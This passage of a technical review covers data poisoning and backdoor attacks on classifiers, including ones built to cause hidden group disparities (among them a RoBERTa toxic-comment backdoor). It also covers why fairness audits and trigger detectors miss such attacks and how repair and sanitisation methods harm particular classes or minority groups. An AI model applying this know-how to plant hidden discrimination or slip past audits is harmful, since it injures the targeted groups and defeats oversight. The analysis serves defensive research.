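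The older attack, random anchoring, produced the clearest case of hidden disparity. With logistic regression on COMPAS, it widened the equalised odds gap by 33.6 pp but lowered accuracy by only 0.3 pp. This can happen because the subgroups are small. People in the smaller gender group whose correct label is 0 are only 6.6% of the data, so a 33.6 pp rise in errors among them would lower overall accuracy by 2.2 pp, and modest gains elsewhere could offset that. But the attack had much less effect on naive Bayes, made the decision tree slightly fairer, and needed as much poisoned data as clean data.

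### Whether fairness constraints make a model easier to poison

One way to make a model fairer is to minimise its error while keeping the equalised odds gap on the training data below a limit δ. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue that such constraints give an attacker more influence over the model.

This happens because the constraint makes each subgroup's error rate count equally, regardless of the subgroup's size. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 clean training examples are minority members with the label 1, and the attacker adds 100 misleading examples to this subgroup. An ordinary model can get all the added examples wrong, get everything else right, and still be right on 91% of the training data. Under an exact constraint, the same mistakes give the subgroup an error rate of 50%, so the model must either have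 the same error rate among majority members with the label 1 or fit the poisoned examples. If the subgroup had 400 clean examples, the same poison would produce an error rate of only 20%.

Chang and colleagues searched for the most harmful poison against a logistic regression model trained on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute. Their most effective attack put most of the poison in the smallest subgroup, Black people with the label 1. In one version of the attack, the attacker only chooses which real examples enter the training data, without changing their labels or features. In a stronger version, the attacker can also flip labels.

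The results matched the arithmetic. Ordinary models got almost none of the poisoned examples right, which means they mostly ignored them. Constrained models with δ = 0.01 got about 20% right when the poison amounted to a tenth of the clean data, and almost 40% when it amounted to a fifth. At the larger amount, the constrained models were hardly more accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer, and noticeably less accurate than the ordinary models. With the same poison, the majority lost more accuracy than the minority in the constrained models, while the minority lost more in the ordinary ones.

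There is therefore good evidence that constraints reduce robustness, at least for this type of model. Chang and colleagues report the same pattern on census data. To make the task cleaner, they removed the examples that a trained model got most wrong, but they let the attacker use them, which could have exaggerated the effect. However, adding randomly chosen hard examples did little damage, so the attacker's choice of examples mattered more than their difficulty.

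They also claim that poison can make a constrained model more discriminatory than an ordinary one. The table shows the equalised odds gap on clean test data, averaged over 100 runs, with a tenth as much poisoned data as clean data.

| Poison | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 pp | 11 pp | 6 pp | 7 pp |
| Real examples, chosen to harm an ordinary model | 26 pp | 19 pp | 30 pp | 27 pp |
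| Flipped labels, chosen to harm an ordinary model | 28 pp | 13 pp | 19 pp | 25 pp |
| Real examples, chosen to harm a constrained model | not given | 29 pp | 37 pp | 53 pp |
| Flipped labels, chosen to harm a constrained model | not given | 28 pp | 39 pp | 55 pp |

Constrained models clearly lose the fairness that the constraint was meant to guarantee. They satisfy the constraint on the training data, so an owner who checks only those data would see no problem, but they show gaps of up to 55 pp on new people. It is less clear that an ordinary model would have done better with the same data. In the two rows that allow the comparison, the constrained models were about as unfair as the ordinary one, or less so. No test result is available for an ordinary model trained on the poison in the last two rows. With the real examples from the fourth row, the ordinary model's gap on the training data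 was 54 pp, but that figure includes the poison itself.

So it matters whether the attacker knows about the constraint. Chang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the constraint, the clean training data and the type of model, which is much more than Jagielski and colleagues assume.

### Backdoors that work mainly on one group

To discriminate without lowering accuracy on clean data, an attacker can make the disparity depend on a trigger. Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Un-Fair Trojan*, using federated learning and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The poisoned images had a small box in the corner and labels that matched the person's gender or age group.

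The attack worked when the malicious participant could scale up its parameters enough to replace the shared model. The demographic parity gap between genders rose from 23.1 to 40.0 pp and the gap between age groups from 50.5 to 61.5 pp, while accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.9%. Furth and colleagues present this as a best case for the attacker, who has to know the other participants' parameters. When 10% or 20% of the participants sent poisoned models without this scaling, the gaps hardly changed and accuracy fell to between 71.5% and 77.0%.

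Accuracy was also a weak test here because it was averaged over the 40 attributes that the model predicts for each photograph. If the model newly misclassified one attribute in half of all photographs, the average would fall by only 1.25 percentage points.

Both this paper and *Unfair Trojan* (2025), a later book chapter by the same researchers, report that the attack increases demographic parity by up to 30%. The percentages in the 2022 paper are relative changes. Its result closest to 30% comes from a label-flipping attack without a trigger, which raised the gap between races on COMPAS from 73.2 to 94.4 pp, a 29% increase, and lowered accuracy by 4.7 pp. A gap of 73 pp before any attack is surprisingly large, so the changes are probably more informative than the absolute gaps.

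Two later attacks made the trigger's effect depend on the group. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) did this for photographs, and Xue and colleagues applied the same idea to text. Their first attempts, which put the trigger only on examples from the target group and gave those examples the attacker's label, failed. On face photographs, the attack success rate was 99.6% for women, the target group, but it was also 98.9% for men. Every training image with the trigger had the attacker's label, so the trigger alone predicted that label perfectly, and the model could fit those images without using the person's gender.

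The success rate began to depend on the group once the training data also contained triggered examples from other groups with their correct labels. The combination of trigger and group then determined the label, rather than the trigger alone. On the face images, the success rate fell to 35.3% for men and 90.4% for women. Adjusting the trigger's pattern widened the gap, with rates of 22.1% for men and 97.1% for women.

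A simple example shows how a backdoor that works on only one demographic group might affect clean inputs. Suppose the score for the attacker's class is c for every input, plus a if the trigger is present and b if the person belongs to the target group, and the model chooses that class when the total is above zero. The attack works on the target group only if a + b + c is positive, and it spares other groups only if a + c is negative, so b must be positive. Members of the target group are therefore closer to the decision boundary than everyone else even without the trigger, and some of their clean inputs might cross it. A deep network can avoid this by responding only to the combination of trigger and group.

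The table gives results for one network per task, ResNet-18 for images and RoBERTa for text. The last two columns show the group accuracy gap.

| Task | Target group and attacker's answer | ASR, target group | ASR, others | Gap on clean inputs, before → after | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces (FairFace) | Women → "0–9 years" | 97.1% | 22.1% | 1.0 → 1.0 pp | 49.6 pp |
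| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | Dark skin → "malignant" | 93.6% | 12.4% | 5.0 → 4.5 pp | 57.6 pp |
| Skin conditions (ISIC) | Patients under 20 → a skin cancer | 88.9% | 4.3% | 13.1 → 13.7 pp | 65.7 pp |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Jewish topics → "non-toxic" | 91.1% | 21.8% | 2.7 → 3.2 pp | 45.5 pp |
| Sentiment (Twitter-EEC) | Female → "negative" | 78.4% | 27.1% | 3.2 → 4.0 pp | 49.1 pp |

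The attack does not fully separate the groups. In three of the five tasks, more than a fifth of triggered inputs from other groups still got the attacker's answer. The trigger also became less selective with less poison. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate on FairFace from 15% to 1%, the success rate was 87.6% for women and 40.9% for men.

These attacks differ in how easily someone could add the trigger. A person who posts toxic comments only has to include certain words, and the harm then falls on the people the comments are about. To cause a false cancer diagnosis for a dark-skinned patient, someone has to tamper with that patient's photograph, and anyone with that access might have simpler ways to do harm.

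### Why an audit on clean data finds nothing

Fairness audits usually compare groups on ordinary test data without triggers, where the attack barely changes the gap. Across the nine combinations of text model and data set that Xue and colleagues tested, this clean gap grew by 0.5 pp on average and never by as much as 1 pp. Overall clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.6 pp. For images, the change in the gap ranged from −0.5 to +2.0 pp.

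The largest change occurred when a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, classified skin conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. Its clean gap between dark and light skin grew from 4.8 to 6.7 pp, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 pp. This could be the kind of spillover that the simple model predicts, or ordinary variation between training runs. An auditor who tested only the finished model couldn't tell which, because they wouldn't know what the gap would have been without poison. On ISIC, even the unpoisoned model had a gap of 13 pp.

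Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues report fairness on clean inputs only as the accuracy gap between groups, which can be small while the equalised odds gap is large. If the backdoor made the skin model misclassify more harmless conditions as malignant in dark-skinned patients without a trigger, and fewer malignant ones as harmless, the two changes could cancel out in that group's accuracy. An audit that compared error rates separately for malignant and harmless conditions might find a disparity that the accuracy gap hides. Neither paper publishes the figures needed to check this.

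Searching for a trigger group by group has not worked well so far. Zheng and colleagues adapted a standard detector, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, to search each group within each class. They tested it on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each of three data sets. On two of the data sets, it flagged clean models as often as backdoored ones. Xue and colleagues used a similar method for text and got 14 out of 20 correct (70%). Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time.

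### Gaps that nobody intended

An attack can also widen a gap that the attacker isn't targeting. When Chang and colleagues poisoned an ordinary model, they aimed only to lower its overall accuracy, but the poison also raised its average equalised odds gap from 21 to 26 pp with real examples and to 28 pp with flipped labels. Averaged over 100 runs, a rise of 5 pp is too large to be chance. However, single runs typically differed from the average by 7 or 8 pp, so the owner of one model could not tell that its gap had grown.

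As baselines, the two papers on group-dependent triggers also tested ordinary backdoors, which use the trigger on every group alike. On FairFace, the success rate was 99.9% for women and 99.7% for men, and the clean accuracy gap widened from 0.96 to 1.21 pp. On the toxic comments, two ordinary backdoors each had success rates of 98.1% for comments on Jewish topics and 97.9% for the others, but one widened the clean accuracy gap from 2.7 to 3.9 pp and the other narrowed it to 2.0 pp.

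These results give limited support to the view that an ordinary backdoor leaves clean inputs unharmed. The changes are small and go in both directions, so they look more like variation between training runs than a consistent effect. But women are a large share of the faces in FairFace, and neither experiment tested combinations such as older women of one race. In a group that small, the poisoned examples might outnumber the clean ones, and a loss of 20 or 30 percentage points would barely change the gap between men and women.

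## The view that repairing a model does the class-level damage

Ordinary backdoors changed the accuracy gap between demographic groups by little more than a percentage point, and sometimes narrowed it. Some researchers expect larger losses in accuracy when an owner tries to remove a backdoor. To stop the trigger from producing the target label, a repair method has to change how the model computes that label's score, and clean images of the target class depend on the same computation. A repaired model could therefore stop responding to the trigger and keep its overall accuracy, but do much worse on one class.

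### How repair methods work

The surest remedy is to train a new model on clean data, but an owner who bought the model or no longer has trustworthy training data can't do this. Repair methods instead modify the existing model, usually with a small set of trusted clean examples.

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the trusted examples. They never contain the trigger, so the model may gradually forget it.
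- **Pruning** switches off some of the network's neurons. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons in which small disturbances easily upset the model's answers.
- **Distillation** uses one model to teach another. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model is the teacher, and the original learns to match the copy's patterns of attention to each image.
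- **Adversarial unlearning** searches for a change to the input that causes errors, as a trigger would, and trains the model to resist it. I-BAU repeats these two steps for several rounds.
- **Distance-driven optimisation**, or D3, moves the weights away from their backdoored values while limiting the error on the trusted examples.

### Why the target class is at risk

Pruning does not harm performance on clean images if only the trigger uses the pruned neurons. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their traffic sign network, but in other networks the trigger and the clean images share neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. In its pruning test, the experimenters switched off neurons in the last hidden layer, starting with those that fired least on clean data, and stopped once clean accuracy had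 fallen by 4 percentage points. The ASR did not change in three settings and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The paper's explanation is that the attacker never touched the weights, so the model had to learn the trigger with neurons it already used for clean images.

As an invented example, suppose the backdoor and the class "bird" share a neuron that adds 2 to the bird score for clean birds, 6 for any image with the trigger, and 0 for everything else. The bird score exceeds the next-highest class score by 1.5 for a typical clean bird and by 4 for a cat with the trigger, so the model labels both "bird". Removing the neuron lowers the triggered cat's bird score by 6, which stops the backdoor. It also lowers the clean bird's score by 2, so the model now misclassifies the bird.

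Weakening the neuron instead of removing it works only within a narrow range. A cut of more than two thirds stops the backdoor, but a cut of more than three quarters makes the model misclassify the bird. If the neuron responded to the trigger with strength 8 instead of 6, or if the bird's correct label led by only 1 instead of 1.5, no cut would stop the backdoor and still keep the bird correctly classified.

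### A repair that erased the whole target class

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, found this problem in their own method. They pass a few hundred images through the backdoored model and record how strongly each part of the network responds. They then rescale the weights in the later half of the network, reducing those that belong to the strongest responses. If the defender knows the trigger, the images contain it, and the edit suppresses whatever the trigger activates. Another version uses clean images, for defenders who don't know the trigger.

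In their main experiment, Hsieh and colleagues used an attack that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a white patch and had birds as its target class. They tracked accuracy on clean birds separately. The table gives averages of three runs, and its edited models come from the version of the method that is given the trigger.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94.5% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
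| Trained from scratch on clean data | 4.0% | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| Edited | 0.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Edited, then briefly fine-tuned | 9.8% | 59.9% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 6.0% | 52.6% | 33.9% |
| NAD | 4.5% | 53.0% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 5.3% | 69.6% | 58.1% |

The edited model misclassified every bird image. Birds are a tenth of the data, so this alone should have lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 pp, but clean accuracy fell by only 5.0 pp. Accuracy on the other nine classes must have risen slightly, perhaps because the model no longer labelled some of their images as birds.

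To restore accuracy on birds, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned the edited model for one pass over the clean images and one over the same images with the trigger. That accuracy rose to 42.1%, but overall clean accuracy fell by another 5.6 pp. Since the birds' recovery added about 4.2 pp to the overall figure, the other nine classes must have lost about 11 pp each on average. The extra step therefore spread the harm over more classes without reducing the total. A lower learning rate gave a better balance, with 47.2% accuracy on birds and 67.6% overall, but the ASR rose again to 17.8%.

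On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average concealed the problem almost completely. Hsieh and colleagues counted an answer here as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses. After the edit and the restoring step, clean accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 45.2% for the backdoored model. Accuracy on the target class was 4.1%. They don't report that class's accuracy before the edit, but an average class would have started at about 45%.

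Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their composite score for comparing methods doesn't capture the complete loss of a class, a limitation it shares with the benchmark scores described earlier. The score multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the ratio of the repaired model's clean accuracy to that of a model trained on clean data. Editing with 50 images scored 92.4, although the edited model recognised no birds. Fine-tuning with the known trigger penalises any difference between the network's responses to an image with and without the trigger. It scored 93.0, and the resulting model still recognised nearly all birds.

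That last method shows that repair does not have to harm the target class, but it requires knowledge of the trigger and many clean images. With 500 clean images instead of 5,000, it left the attack success rate at 87%.

These models were weak by the standards of CIFAR-10, where similar networks often exceed 90% accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning damaged them badly across all classes. The size of the losses may not carry over to better models. The table does include a rare and useful comparison between the backdoored model and one that never saw poison. Their accuracies on birds differ by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. In these runs, the poison therefore had no detectable effect on accuracy on birds, but the repair eliminated that accuracy.

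### Same overall accuracy, very different target classes

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) measured how closely the trigger and the target class are entangled, using four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. For each trigger, Yu compared the network's features for the same images with and without it and found the main direction, u, in which the trigger moves them. The target class's direction is w, its weights in the last layer. The cosine of the angle between u and w was between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 means parallel. This close alignment is expected, because a trigger works by raising the target class's score.

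Suppose a defender deletes the direction u from an image's features h. The target score then falls by

δₜ = (h · u)(u · w),

and the best competing score rises by some amount δₒ, which can be negative. If the target class led by a margin m, the model changes its answer when

m < δₜ + δₒ.

Yu derived this condition for triggered images, but the same algebra applies to clean images of the target class. Deleting the direction removes the backdoor selectively only if triggered images meet the condition and clean images of the target class don't.

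In the experiments, deleting the direction mostly failed on both counts. Averaged over the four triggers, it left the ASR at 66.5% and cut accuracy on the target class, aeroplanes, from 96.9% to 76.5%. Overall clean accuracy fell by about 1.8 pp. A 20.4 pp loss in one class out of ten lowers overall accuracy by 2.0 pp, so essentially all of the damage fell on aeroplanes. LEACE, a gentler way of erasing the trigger, kept aeroplane accuracy at 99.6% but left the ASR at 99.2%.

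InstantForget, Yu's own method, is meant to avoid this choice. It leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is in use, so it is not repair in the strict sense. It flags any image whose features lie unusually far from the clean average, with a threshold that also flags about a tenth of clean images. It then replaces the flagged image's features with the average features of clean images outside the target class.

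| Target class | ASR after the defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 7.1% | 89.2% | 84.7% |
| Cars | 5.2% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Cats | 8.2% | 88.5% | 72.6% |

Clean accuracy is nearly the same in each row, but accuracy on the target class varies by 21 pp. Some of that variation probably existed before the defence, since cats are usually among the hardest classes in CIFAR-10. Yu gives a starting accuracy only for aeroplanes. Accuracy on that class fell 12.2 pp, from 96.9% to 84.7%, while overall accuracy fell 6.2 pp. A model trained on clean data had 96.4% accuracy on aeroplanes, so here too the backdoor itself had not hurt the target class.

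The method may do more harm to a class that Yu did not examine. At the settings used, every flagged image receives identical features, so the model assigns them all to the same class, which is not the target. In the aeroplane experiments, the 6.2 pp fall in accuracy means at least 620 new errors per 10,000 clean images, all with that class's label. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 images belong to the class, so its precision is at most about 62%. The class's accuracy would not show this, because flagged images that do belong to it now get the right label automatically.

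### Three measures of loss by class

Hsieh and Yu each measured the class they expected to suffer. Song and colleagues measured every class, so readers can check whether the target class is the right one to watch.

Their measures start from Rᵢ, the change in clean accuracy on class i, here from the backdoored model to the repaired one. The class loss counts only declines:

Dᵢ = max(0, −Rᵢ).

A class that falls from 80% to 65% has a loss of 15 percentage points, and a class that improves has a loss of zero. Gains in one class therefore can't cancel losses in another the way they do in the average.

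Worst-class loss is the largest Dᵢ, so it doesn't measure how many classes were damaged. Song and colleagues therefore add the tail loss, which is the average Dᵢ over the most affected fifth of the classes. Suppose two repairs of a 20-class model both have a worst-class loss of 30 pp. The first harms no other class, while the second also lowers accuracy on three others by 28, 26 and 24 pp. The tail covers four classes, so the tail loss is 7.5 pp for the first repair and 27 pp for the second.

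A fifth of the classes is not always a whole number, so the formal definition is

tail loss = min over η of [ η + (1 / 0.2C) Σ max(0, Dᵢ − η) ],

where C is the number of classes and η is a cut-off that the formula chooses. With 100 classes this equals the plain average of the 20 largest losses. With 43 it counts the eight largest in full and gives the ninth a weight of 0.6.

### How the experiment chose its repaired models

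Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They planted three backdoors, each targeting the first class in the list. BadNets adds a small white square, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. They poisoned 10% of the training data for BadNets and WaNet. They then applied fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD, I-BAU and D3, each with 5% of the training data as trusted examples, and repeated every repair three times.

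The result of most repair methods depends on how long they run or how much they prune. Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired model, discarded those with an ASR above 10%, and kept the one with the highest overall clean accuracy. They calculated the class losses only after making this choice. A careful defender using the usual two numbers would choose the same way, so the losses are not the result of a deliberately clumsy repair.

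Fine-tuning and NAD never got the attack success rate of the Input-Aware attack below 10%. That left 16 pairs of attack and repair on each of the three data sets, or 48 in total.

### Losses behind a stable average

Overall accuracy did not fall in 27 of the 48 cases, but the worst-class loss in those cases still ranged from 0.75 to 25.2 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 results are the most striking. Each cell gives the change in overall accuracy, the tail loss and the worst-class loss, in that order, in percentage points.

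| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 / 7.1 / 13.7 | +1.98 / 3.3 / 9.0 | ASR stayed above 10% |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.55 / 6.5 / 16.0 | −1.14 / 9.3 / 15.7 | +5.17 / 3.6 / 9.7 |
| NAD | −8.98 / 22.0 / 30.3 | −3.14 / 13.9 / 19.0 | ASR stayed above 10% |
| ANP | −1.91 / 12.4 / 52.0 | +2.20 / 4.3 / 16.7 | +0.22 / 6.4 / 11.3 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 / 17.3 / 29.0 | −1.46 / 11.7 / 24.5 | −0.69 / 15.9 / 29.5 |
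| D3 | −7.72 / 18.2 / 29.7 | −7.07 / 17.6 / 25.7 | +0.72 / 11.1 / 25.0 |

D3 cut the ASR of Input-Aware to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 pp, an almost ideal repair by the usual standards. Yet in each of the three runs, at least one class lost between 24 and 26 pp of accuracy. The 20 most affected classes lost an average of 11.1 pp (the tail loss).

ANP's result on BadNets is more extreme but more concentrated. One class lost 52 percentage points of accuracy, which accounts for only about half a point of the 1.91-point fall in overall accuracy.

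Average accuracy gives some indication of class-level damage. With BadNets, NAD and D3 had the largest overall losses and also the largest tail losses. The average is misleading mainly when it looks good. With WaNet, fine-tuning raised overall accuracy by 1.98 pp and ANP raised it by 2.20 pp, but the worst-class loss was 9.0 pp with fine-tuning and 16.7 pp with ANP.

The harm was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the worst-class loss ranged from 0.75 to 18.0 pp. On GTSRB, where there are fewer classes than in CIFAR-100 and accuracy is much higher, it ranged from 5.3 to 29.4 pp and mostly fell on a few classes. Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, especially in classes with few test images, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the largest.

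### Whether the target class suffers most

In 36 of the 48 cases, the target class was not the worst-hit class in any run. On GTSRB with WaNet, the target class lost nothing under any repair method, while some other class lost between 5.3 and 16.4 pp. Someone who followed Hsieh and checked only the target class would have missed all of that harm.

The figure of 36 needs some context, though. With 100 classes, a randomly chosen class would be the worst in only one run in a hundred, so the target could be unusually vulnerable and still rarely come last. On CIFAR-10 a random class would come last in a tenth of the runs, and the target did so in 17 of 46. (The runs share backdoored models, so they aren't independent.)

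Much of this comes from one method, ANP. The target class was the worst in every run in only five cases, all of which used ANP. Three were on CIFAR-10, one for each attack, and two were on CIFAR-100, with BadNets and WaNet. The 52 pp loss was one of these five. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, ANP lowered the target class's accuracy by 15.5 pp and no other class's by more than about 2 pp. The target class's loss alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.55 pp, more than the 1.20 pp it fell.

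The argument about shared neurons predicts this. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune the network after ANP, so it could not relearn what the removed neurons had done for clean images. Fine-Pruning includes that step, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered the target class's accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. But the argument doesn't explain why ANP did no harm to the target class on GTSRB.

Most of the other harm seems to need a different explanation, possibly the small number of trusted examples. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the training data is 2,500 images, or about 25 per class, down from 500, and Song and colleagues drew them without balancing the classes. A method that changes the weights a lot then has to relearn each class from very few images, and some classes may do worse by chance.

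Within each repetition, every method used the same trusted images, so if those images alone determined which classes were harmed, different methods should harm the same classes. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between each pair of methods with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of classes in both methods' most affected fifth divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The median over all pairs was 0.22, and values ranged from 0.04 to 0.75.

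With 100 classes, a similarity of 0.22 means that two methods share about seven of their 20 most affected classes. Two random sets of 20 would share four on average. The overlap is a little more than chance, but the classes harmed by one repair would still be a poor predictor of those harmed by another. Similarity was highest between some methods that include a stage of ordinary training. For instance, it was 0.61 between Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with WaNet, but only 0.04 between NAD and I-BAU.

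### Other weightings, targets and networks

Of the three data sets, only GTSRB has classes of unequal size. Song and colleagues recalculated its results with equal weight for each class. This shifted the change in accuracy by 0.46 pp on average and by 0.88 pp at most. The equally weighted average did not fall in 14 of the 16 cases, yet all 16 had a positive tail loss. Against the WaNet attack, I-BAU raised this average by 1.31 pp while accuracy on one class fell by 16.4 pp.

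The gap between average and tail also remained when the target class changed on CIFAR-100. For D3 and Input-Aware, overall accuracy rose by 0.11 to 0.72 pp across three target classes, while the tail loss stayed between 11.1 and 12.9 pp.

The network mattered much more. After D3 repaired models backdoored with BadNets on CIFAR-100, the tail loss was 18.2 pp with ResNet18, 15.0 pp with PreActResNet18 and 4.6 pp with VGG19. After ANP repaired models backdoored with WaNet, the loss was largest with PreActResNet18, at 15.4 pp, compared with 4.3 pp with ResNet18 and 2.6 pp with VGG19. Results from one network are therefore not enough to rank the repair methods by how well they protect individual classes.

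In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues used two other methods to repair models poisoned by two clean-label attacks that had altered half of the target class's training images. RNP, which finds suspect neurons by making the model unlearn its task and then recover, caused a worst-class loss of 13.8 pp after one attack but only 1.5 pp after the other. FST, a variant of fine-tuning, caused losses of 2.0 and 2.8 pp. Repair therefore does not always cause a large class loss, even when the attacker has altered much of a class.

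### Harm measured from a poisoned starting point

All of these results concern image classifiers. Song and colleagues also used only one backdoored model for each combination of data set, network, attack and target class. Their three repetitions show that a loss recurs when the same model is repaired again, but not whether another model, trained in the same way from a different random start, would lose as much or in the same class.

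Class loss compares the repaired model with the backdoored one, so it leaves out any harm the poison had already done. If poisoning lowers a class's accuracy from 80% to 60% and repair leaves it there, the class loss is zero. If repair raises it to 70%, that counts as a gain, although accuracy is still 10 pp below where it started. This is the right comparison for an owner deciding whether to repair a backdoored model, but it can't show what share of the total harm comes from repair.

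Testing this view requires a model that was never poisoned. In the experiments with birds and aeroplanes, such models were about as accurate on the target class as the backdoored ones, which supports the view that repair does the damage. The same comparison was not reported for the other nine classes in either experiment.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, tested how much of the accuracy lost in a repair is related to the backdoor. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same settings but only ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor, and applied the same repair to both. The table shows the loss of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. The backdoored model's figures for ANP and Fine-Pruning were derived from the published differences.

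| Repair | Loss in the backdoored model | Loss in the unpoisoned twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 pp | 0.13 pp |
| NAD | 2.10 pp | 0.33 pp |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 pp | 1.05 pp |
| ANP | 6.50 pp | 2.49 pp |
| I-BAU | 3.85 pp | 5.70 pp |

I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's, so its damage seems to be a general effect of the method. ANP lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 4 pp more than the twin's. This fits Song's results, in which ANP was the only method that consistently harmed the target class, while I-BAU mostly harmed other classes. The comparison is suggestive at best. The backdoored models started about 2 pp below their twins, and Xu and colleagues warn that the differences can't be read as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The figures are also averages over all classes. Repairing twins and comparing their accuracy losses class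 by class would be a much more direct test.

The twins revealed a second problem with the baseline. Training normally starts with large steps and finishes with small ones, which improves accuracy. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet and Input-Aware schedule the first reduction in step size for the moment when training ends, so it never happens. Any repair that includes fine-tuning then completes the training and raises accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that three repair methods raised the accuracy of unpoisoned twins trained with the WaNet settings by 1.84 pp on average. When they changed only the schedule, the repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 pp instead.

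Song and colleagues trained their WaNet models on a normal schedule but used the Input-Aware attack's own training procedure for the Input-Aware models. On CIFAR-100, their Input-Aware model started with 63.6% clean accuracy, against 69.7% for WaNet. The improvements of 0.72 pp with D3 and 5.17 pp with Fine-Pruning may therefore have come partly from continuing unfinished training. The class that lost 24 to 26 pp under D3 would still have done so in a fully trained model, but there might have been fewer gains in other classes to hide the loss.

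## The view that removing suspected poison harms minority groups

Repairing a finished model can greatly reduce its accuracy on individual classes. An owner who still has the training data can try sanitisation instead. The owner rarely knows what the poison looks like, so many methods remove examples that are unusual in some way. Examples from small groups are also unusual, so some researchers expect sanitisation to remove them along with the poison.

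### Opposite responses to a difficult example

Many sanitisation methods assume that poison is hard to learn, so they remove examples that the model keeps getting wrong or that sit apart from the rest. A model trained to minimise average error often does badly on small groups too, and its developers may have no labels showing who belongs to which group. Group-robust training methods from fairness research therefore assume that hard-to-learn examples come from neglected groups, and give them more weight. A sanitisation method would delete many of the same examples.

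Baracaldo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias of the Final Model*, found that many defences made models more robust to poison but less fair. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied this conflict in both directions, using two image datasets with very small groups.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land-birds and water-birds against backgrounds of land or water. Land-birds on land make up 72% of the images, water-birds on water 22%, land-birds on water 3.8%, and water-birds on land 1.2%, or fewer than 60 images. The other set, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs, and the model has to tell whether the person in each one is blond. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, at 0.9%.

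Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used three attacks:

- **A dirty-label backdoor** puts a white square on images from a large group and gives them the label of the smallest group's class. It poisons 1% of the training set.
- **A subpopulation attack** flips labels within a large group, using Jagielski and colleagues' FeatureMatch method. It poisons 2%.
- **Gradient Matching**, the method behind Witches' Brew, makes faint changes to images from the smallest group without changing their labels, so that the model misclassifies five chosen test images. It poisons 1%.

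The backdoor on Waterbirds shows why the two kinds of method conflict. A model that relies on the background will classify a water-bird on land as a land-bird. It will do the same with a poisoned image that shows a land-bird on land with a white square and the label "water-bird". Both predictions differ from the labels, and until the model learns to use the square, its error on the two images is about the same.

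### Extra weight for the poison

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a heavily regularised model, whose settings keep it from memorising individual examples. It then trains a second model on the same data plus many extra copies of the examples the first model misclassified. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used a factor of 100 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.

GEORGE trains an ordinary model and sorts the examples of each class into clusters by their features. It then applies Group DRO, a training rule that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Group DRO normally needs a group label for every training example (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026), but GEORGE uses the clusters in place of those labels.

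The table shows the share of each kind of example that the methods selected for extra weight. For GEORGE, the selected examples are those in the smallest cluster.

| Method, data set | Attack | Poison | Smallest group | Land-birds on water | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
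| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient Matching | 100.0% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | – | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | not given | 12.5% |

Both methods found the smallest group, as intended, but found the poison even more reliably. The Gradient Matching result is less surprising than the others because that poison consists of real minority images. One per cent of Waterbirds is about 48 images, so the attack must have altered most of the smallest group.

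In the first row, JTT turns about 47 poisoned images into 4,700 copies, nearly as many images as in the original training set. It also duplicates the other images it selects, so the poison's share of the data rises from 1% to about 11%.

### How much the attacks gain

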